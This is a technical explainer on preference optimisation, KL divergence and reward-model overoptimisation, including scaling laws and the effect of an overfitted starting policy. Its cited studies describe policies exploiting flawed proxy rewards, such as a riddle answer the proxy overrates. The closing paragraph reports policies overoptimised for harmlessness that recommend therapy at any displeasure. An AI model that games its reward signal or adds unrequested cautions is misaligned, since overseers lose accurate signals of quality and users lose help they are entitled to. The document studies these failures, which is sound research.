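# Overoptimisation in preference optimisation when the starting policy is overfitted

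## Preference optimisation, the reference policy and KL divergence

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. People, or a scoring model that stands in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as helpfulness, tone or a good summary. The model has usually been trained first to imitate example responses, and if that training goes on too long, the model overfits, meaning it fits its examples closely and does worse on everything else. Preference optimisation can also lead to overoptimisation, in which the score that training maximises keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Both problems affect the balance between the reward a model gains and the distance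 it moves from a fixed reference model to gain it.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over complete responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the entire response.

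### From demonstrations to a reward model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues worked out much of the procedure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage, and 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model a more cheerful style. Labellers preferred its text to the original model's in well over 80% of cases.

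The version that became standard has three phases, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to give high probability to example responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that SFT datasets grew from about 10,000 examples when ChatGPT appeared to about a million in Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that follows SFT with about a million preference pairs.

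In the second phase the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt and a labeller marks the winner, $y_w$, and the loser, $y_l$. To turn these choices into a score, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance of winning depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

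Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it is preferred 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward.

A reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible. According to Lambert, practitioners usually make only one pass through the data, because reward models overfit too.

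The result is a proxy reward. The true reward is the preference behind the choices. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers often use a separate "gold" or "oracle" reward model in its place in experiments. The choices are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons, where guessing would give 25%.

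### The objective

The third phase trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from a fixed model, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself generates. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. During training, $r$ is the proxy reward. With the true reward in its place, $J$ can be used to evaluate trained policies, as *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does.

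Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are valid, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few responses. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. According to Lambert, most implementations still include the penalty as of 2026.

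### KL divergence and entropy

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the figure in the objective is the average of this over prompts. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

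Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats in their sentiment task. At that divergence, a typical response from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Log ratios add up along a response, so over the 24 tokens of their continuations, 10 nats comes to a factor of about 1.5 per token. Longer responses can therefore accumulate large divergences from small changes per token, so KL figures from different tasks should be compared with care.

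The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, often called the reverse direction, is an average over the trained policy's own responses. Producing responses that are very rare under the reference increases it sharply, while giving up a response that the reference sometimes produces increases it comparatively little. In the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, dropping such a response altogether would make the divergence infinite. Lambert shows that SFT amounts to minimising a forward divergence, from the distribution of the example responses to the model.

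Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so in practice practitioners estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log ratios. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common setup for RL, in which each token receives a penalty of $\beta$ times the difference in log probability at that token, and the reward model's score is added at the end of the response.

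Entropy measures how widely a single policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Expanding the logarithm in the KL formula gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The $-H(\pi)$ term reduces the penalty by the policy's entropy, which is zero for a policy that always gives the same response.

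### The exact solution

The objective has an exact maximiser, which one can write down without any training:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, then normalised. The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of these reweighted probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to one.

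Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective for one prompt gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states that this result requires $Z(x)$ to be finite and the policies to give positive probability to the same responses. It also notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same factor does not change the optimum. A value such as $\beta = 0.1$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

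For example, suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
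| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

For $\beta = 1$ the KL divergence is $0.179 \ln(0.179/0.5) + 0.292 \ln(0.292/0.3) + 0.529 \ln(0.529/0.2)$, or $-0.184 - 0.008 + 0.515 = 0.323$ nats. The terms for A and B are negative because the new policy makes those responses less likely. Halving $\beta$ increases the reward further, but with more divergence per unit of reward. The first 0.65 of reward adds 0.32 nats, and the next 0.41 adds about 0.6. The last row also shows that KL divergence is asymmetric, since it is 1.21 nats in the forward direction instead of 0.92.

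Actual training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with an artificial reward that they knew exactly, and estimated the best attainable result by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by the formula. Their RL policies fell well short of that result after two million training continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Direct preference optimisation

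Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to do without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is hopeless to compute, since it runs over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimising the negative log probability of the observed choices gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

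$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big( \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) \big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. In the toy case, the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$ has implicit rewards of −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69 for A, B and C. These differ from the original rewards only by a shared constant, so the successive gaps are still exactly 1.

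Each training step raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is close to one when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. If the policy is identical to the reference, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the reference terms, the loss could credit the policy for responses that were already likely before training.

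Lambert's description of the KL divergence in DPO as static, set by $\beta$, is accurate for the exact optimum but much less so for a real run. The loss is computed only on the response pairs in the data, so it doesn't measure divergence on the policy's own responses. Feng and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in all their experiments, but their policies finished between about 12 and about 40 nats from the reference, depending on the starting model and how the team chose response pairs. Ziegler and colleagues also found that RL runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a target divergence.

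Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand, often from other models. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy generates a large new batch of responses, which are labelled before training resumes. Online DPO generates and labels new pairs at every training step. Drawing responses from the policy being trained is called on-policy sampling, and its main advantage is that the labels cover what the policy currently produces.

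### The starting policy and the reference policy

The starting policy is the model whose weights training begins from, and the reference policy is the model used for comparison in the KL penalty. They are usually the same model, and many papers don't distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues set both to the SFT model, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the initial policy as the reference. When the two are the same, KL divergence starts at zero, and the first update can only increase it.

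The starting policy can differ from the reference policy, however. Feng and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference throughout their iterative experiments, but start the second round from the policy that the first round produced. In another of their experiments, the starting policy is a model they deliberately overfitted to a fixed dataset, and the reference is again the SFT model. In both cases, the KL divergence is above zero before the first training step, and the implicit rewards are not all zero.

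The exact solution depends on the reference policy but not on the starting policy. In principle, training with a given reward, reference policy and $\beta$ should therefore reach the same solution from any starting policy that gives every response some probability. In practice, the starting policy can still affect the result, because training is finite and may stop or get stuck before reaching that solution.

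In the toy case, suppose that training starts from a policy with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which almost always gives the worst response. If the original reference stays in place, the run begins with a divergence of 0.37 nats and an average reward of 0.15. The optimum for $\beta = 1$ is still the one in the table, at 0.32 nats, so a successful run ends with more reward and slightly less divergence than it began with. If the concentrated policy is also used as the reference, the divergence starts at zero, but the optimum for $\beta = 1$ has an average reward of only 0.62. This is lower than the original reference's average of 0.70 before any preference training.

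## Overoptimisation and the curve of reward against KL divergence

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers usually look for it by plotting both rewards against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy during training. The two curves normally rise together early in training. A constant gap between them is not a sign of overoptimisation, because the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary.

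A small change makes the toy case with responses A, B and C overoptimise. Suppose the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 come from a proxy, and people actually value C at only 0.2. C might be a long, confident answer that the reward model overrates. The exact solution then gives these averages:

| Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
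| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, β = 0.33 | 1.29 | 1.92 | 0.25 |

The move from the reference to β = 1 takes probability mostly from A, the worst response, so both rewards improve. After that, A has little probability left, and C gains increasingly from B. The proxy reward still rises, but the true reward ends up lower than before training.

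Some authors define overoptimisation differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, count only cases in which the true reward strictly falls. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, count any error in the proxy. Their definition would cover practically every learned reward model, even while the proxy and true rewards are both rising.

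### Reward-model overfitting and KL inefficiency

Reward-model overfitting happens before policy training. The reward model fits its training comparisons more and more closely but gets worse at predicting new ones. In a made-up run, the training loss might fall from 0.60 to 0.48 to 0.35 over three passes, while the loss on held-out comparisons rises from 0.62 to 0.65 to 0.74. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, distinguish this overfitting from overoptimisation and use a small example to show how overfitting can lead to overoptimisation.

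In one example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the training loss keeps falling as the fitted reward of option 3 grows towards infinity, and a policy trained on that reward chooses option 3, whose true reward is 0. If option 3 loses, the reward model overfits just as badly in the other direction, but the policy still chooses option 1. An overfitted reward model therefore doesn't always cause overoptimisation. Stopping reward-model training at the right moment doesn't rule out overoptimisation either, because the learned reward is still a proxy for the true reward.

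KL inefficiency means that the true reward still rises, but reaching a given reward takes more divergence than it would with another method or starting point. In the toy case where the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the exact solution reaches average rewards of 1.35 and 1.76 at 0.32 and 0.92 nats. Policies that never give response B can match those averages, but only at 0.68 and 1.13 nats. Both curves rise, and there is no faulty proxy to exploit.

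At a fixed KL divergence, overoptimisation and KL inefficiency both appear as a true reward lower than was achievable. Telling them apart requires either the proxy reward curve as well or a longer run. Stopping earlier helps against overoptimisation, but in an inefficient run it only lowers the final true reward.

### The laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring the true reward along such a curve would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure how much the policies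 had actually improved.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so it involves no training of the policy. The other method was RL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. For both, they expressed the gold reward in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

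$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall.

The square root is there because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: for small changes to a policy, doubling the change quadruples the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that it also follows from a general limit. Let $\sigma^2$ measure the spread of rewards among the reference policy's responses, and suppose that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. Then for every $t > 0$ the gain in average reward is at most $\mathrm{KL}/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ gives

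$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a policy can gain at most 2 units of reward at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference policy, and at most 4 units at 8 nats. No algorithm can exceed these limits, because they depend only on the rewards of the reference policy's responses.

With made-up best-of-n coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the slope of the curve, $a - 2bd$, is zero at $d = a/2b = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The gold reward there is $2.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1.25$, or $a^2/4b$ in general. (One figure caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but under the fitted law it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At $d = 4$ the reward has dropped to 0.8, the same as at $d = 1$. Halving $b$ would double both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs.

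The RL curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 7.4$, or about 55 nats, with a reward of 1.48. At 6.25 nats the RL reward is only 1.04, which is lower than best-of-n's, although RL eventually reaches a higher reward. The RL formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite, as the authors acknowledge.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and the law then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). It describes averages, and results on single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34.

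Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In the RL runs $a$ hardly changed, and nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller $b$. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Making four passes instead of one over the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

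Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects for gold reward and noise in equal parts, so each extra point of proxy reward still raises the gold reward by half a point on average.

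### What a KL penalty does to the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their RL runs and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping it sooner would have done. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also discourages large moves away from the most recent policy, so even the unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained.

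Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and wrong labels on a quarter of the comparisons. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and final performance suffered significantly. They also trained five reward models and scored each response by either the lowest of the five rewards or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was then enough, with no notable loss of performance. This fits the earlier finding fairly well, because the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved along the curve, while the ensemble's more cautious scores improved the curve itself.

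In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy and no gain in true reward. Suppose one response in a million has a proxy reward inflated by 1,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average proxy reward and about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. If one response in a trillion has a reward inflated by a million, raising its probability to one in a million gives the same gain and adds only about 0.00001 nats. A heavy-tailed distribution always contains more extreme errors, so the same gain is possible with even less divergence.

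If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found none worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03. The independence assumption is less plausible, and they think that real reward models violate it. Some researchers have proposed penalties based on chi-squared divergence instead, which punish large increases in a response's probability more heavily.

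### KL divergence as a yardstick

KL divergence is a useful measure of how far optimisation has gone within one method. Lambert adds that practitioners watch it during training because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. It is less useful for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in reaching its peak and in declining from it. Best-of-n only picks among responses sampled from the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In RL, each step starts where the last one ended, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty.

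A large KL divergence is not by itself evidence of overoptimisation, because a policy can also drift in ways that change neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as by using different synonyms. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike, although RL peaked at a higher gold reward.

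For best-of-n, researchers rarely measure the KL divergence and instead calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Mroueh shows that this formula is in general only an upper bound. It is exact under idealised conditions in which rewards vary continuously and no two responses tie. But if the initial policy gives just two responses, each half the time, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time. The divergence then cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is, while the formula gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. The more the initial policy concentrates on a few responses, the more the formula can overstate the divergence.

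### The same shape without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, so it isn't obvious that it can overoptimise in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three losses depend on the difference between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. DPO's loss keeps shrinking as that difference grows, but ever more slowly. SLiC's loss is zero once the difference passes a fixed margin, and IPO's loss grows as the difference moves away from a fixed target in either direction.

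The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$. They measured the true reward by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell under all three losses. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small $\beta$ reached their best win rate within the first quarter of one pass through the data. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the summaries got worse.

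IPO was less prone to this than the other two and ended at lower divergences for the same $\beta$. The smallest model did worst, moving furthest from its reference and declining almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, did about as well. These results support a hump-shaped curve and the square-root scale but don't settle which formula is right.

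The proxy reward is harder to identify in this setting. The natural candidate is the implicit reward, but Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately it ranked response pairs and how good the policy was. They attribute this to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the dataset contains one preference for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so can one that gives nearly all of it to the third, which nobody has rated.

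The pattern has also appeared with a newer kind of reward, in which a language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on such scores from a small model. A stronger model from another developer served as the gold judge. On hard medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

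A fixed difference in standards between the two judges would shift one curve up or down by a constant, so it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues admit that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern. They therefore also looked at the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like.

### How much divergence the data can support

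Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the policy could use the data better by diverging further, but if $\log M$ is smaller, further divergence brings no gain.

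The proof uses a simple model with a large pool of possible responses, whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$. Any given prompt makes a random share $p$ of them relevant. The KL limit is Mroueh's $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data limit comes from counting the relevant responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. At best, a policy finds the highest-reward response among those roughly $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. The exact bound has $1 + 2pM$ inside the logarithm.

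With $p = 0.01$, a made-up value, 600 comparisons support about 2.6 nats and a gain of at most $2.3\sigma$, while 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats and a gain of at most $4.2\sigma$. Five hundred times as much data doesn't quite double the maximum gain. Past 8.7 nats, the policy can only move probability among responses that the comparisons give no information about, or make other changes that increase the KL divergence without improving its choice.

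This explains why the true reward can stall. It doesn't by itself explain why the true reward can fall, because the proxy in this construction is the best possible estimate from the data and rates every untested response as average. A trained reward model will score some untested responses too high. If the policy is still below its limit on KL divergence, optimisation moves probability onto those responses.

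To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. All responses came from one fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They optimised against each proxy using either best-of-n, with $n$ up to 8,192, or tilting, which approximates the exact solution by reweighting sampled responses. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward on its curve, and they checked which function of $M$ best described these peaks. The table gives the share of variation that each function explained in four of their settings. In the settings with noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

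| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, because $\log M$ ranges only from 6.4 to 12.6 and $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost linear in $\log M$ over that range. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but couldn't distinguish it from $\log M$ for the smallest proxy.

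Each data point is the peak of a curve, so these experiments test the role of $M$ but not that of $K$, which is supported by the proof and earlier work. The team trained no policies and used no human preferences. The law is a reasonable guide to how slowly the useful KL budget grows with data, but it doesn't give the right budget for a particular training run, which would depend on $p$.

### What the laws hold fixed

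Each of these curves starts from one given policy. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned every initial policy on demonstrations for two passes, and Rafailov and colleagues did so for one. Aouad and colleagues sampled from a single finished model. Gao and colleagues also set the initial policy's average reward to zero and measured divergence from that policy, so their curves pass through the origin. Any effect of the initial policy on the shape of the curve is included in $a$ and $b$.

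Their closest test of the starting policy's effect compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one began with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so the better initial policy did not overoptimise more or sooner. Rafailov and colleagues found that size had a strong effect in DPO, but there the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy. Neither comparison includes a policy trained on its demonstrations for too many epochs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) varied the starting policy between rounds of reward-model training and found that no alternative beat returning to the SFT model.

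The $\sigma$ in Mroueh's limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, describes the spread of rewards under the reference policy, which overfitting could reduce. If the overfitted policy is also the reference and has concentrated on a few similar responses, $\sigma$ is likely to be small, so the same KL divergence allows a smaller gain in reward. If the policy always gives the same response, $\sigma$ is zero and no finite KL divergence can increase the reward. If training starts from the overfitted policy but keeps a broader reference, $\sigma$ doesn't change. The run then begins at some $d$ above zero, with a reward that may be well below the fitted curve, and none of these laws predicts whether it will reach that curve.

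## What an overfitted starting policy is and why it changes the trade-off

An overfitted policy has been trained on a fixed dataset until its loss on held-out examples rises and its probability concentrates on few responses. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people answer it with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, but the fine-tuning dataset happens to contain only A. A policy that matches those percentages has a training loss of $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ on this prompt. Further training might move its probabilities to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, which cuts the training loss to 0.02. But its average loss on new answers from the same people is then 1.80, twice the earlier policy's 0.90.

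The rise in validation loss can be much smaller in a real run. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to a mix of wireless-signal and general problems. The validation loss fell from 1.01 to about 0.684 and then rose slowly to about 0.71, while the training loss kept falling to about 0.36. The last checkpoint was also a noticeably worse starting point for RL than an earlier one.

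Another sign of overfitting is a fall in token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, averaged over positions. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that it dropped markedly after each of about ten passes through the data, and interprets this as possible overfitting. The timing is consistent with that interpretation, because each new pass repeats examples the model has already seen.

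Repeated samples also become more similar. In the example, two independent samples are identical 46% of the time under the earlier policy and 96% of the time under the later one. Long responses rarely match word for word, so in practice one checks whether they share an opening, structure or final answer.

The usual SFT loss encourages all this because it treats the example's token as the only correct one at each position, so the loss keeps falling as that token's probability approaches 1. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, argue that this loss often makes models over-concentrate on particular response patterns and leaves RL less to explore. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that models trained on small, curated datasets often overfit to the dominant patterns and underrepresent rarer ones.

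None of these signs is enough on its own. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026), entropy roughly halved in two coding models during SFT, but only one became a worse starting point for RL. High entropy doesn't prove useful variety either. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an entropy bonus during SFT raised token entropy without raising the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Held-out loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise while the model's most likely answer is still improving.

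### Long training, specialisation and overoptimisation

A model can train for many passes over its data without overfitting. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that unmodified SFT generalises well when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include written-out reasoning. A model can train for a long time on such data and still improve on held-out examples.

Specialisation also lowers entropy, which is often appropriate. If people actually answered with A 98% of the time, B 1.5% and C 0.5%, the concentrated policy would be correct, and its held-out loss would be 0.11, against 0.53 for the broad policy. The held-out examples therefore have to come from the task the model is meant for, because a model trained for arithmetic may get worse at predicting poetry without having overfitted its arithmetic data.

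A policy that RL has already overoptimised against a reward model can be mistaken for an overfitted one, because RL also lowers entropy and makes samples more alike. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that gave the same exaggerated replies to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to overoptimising for harmlessness.

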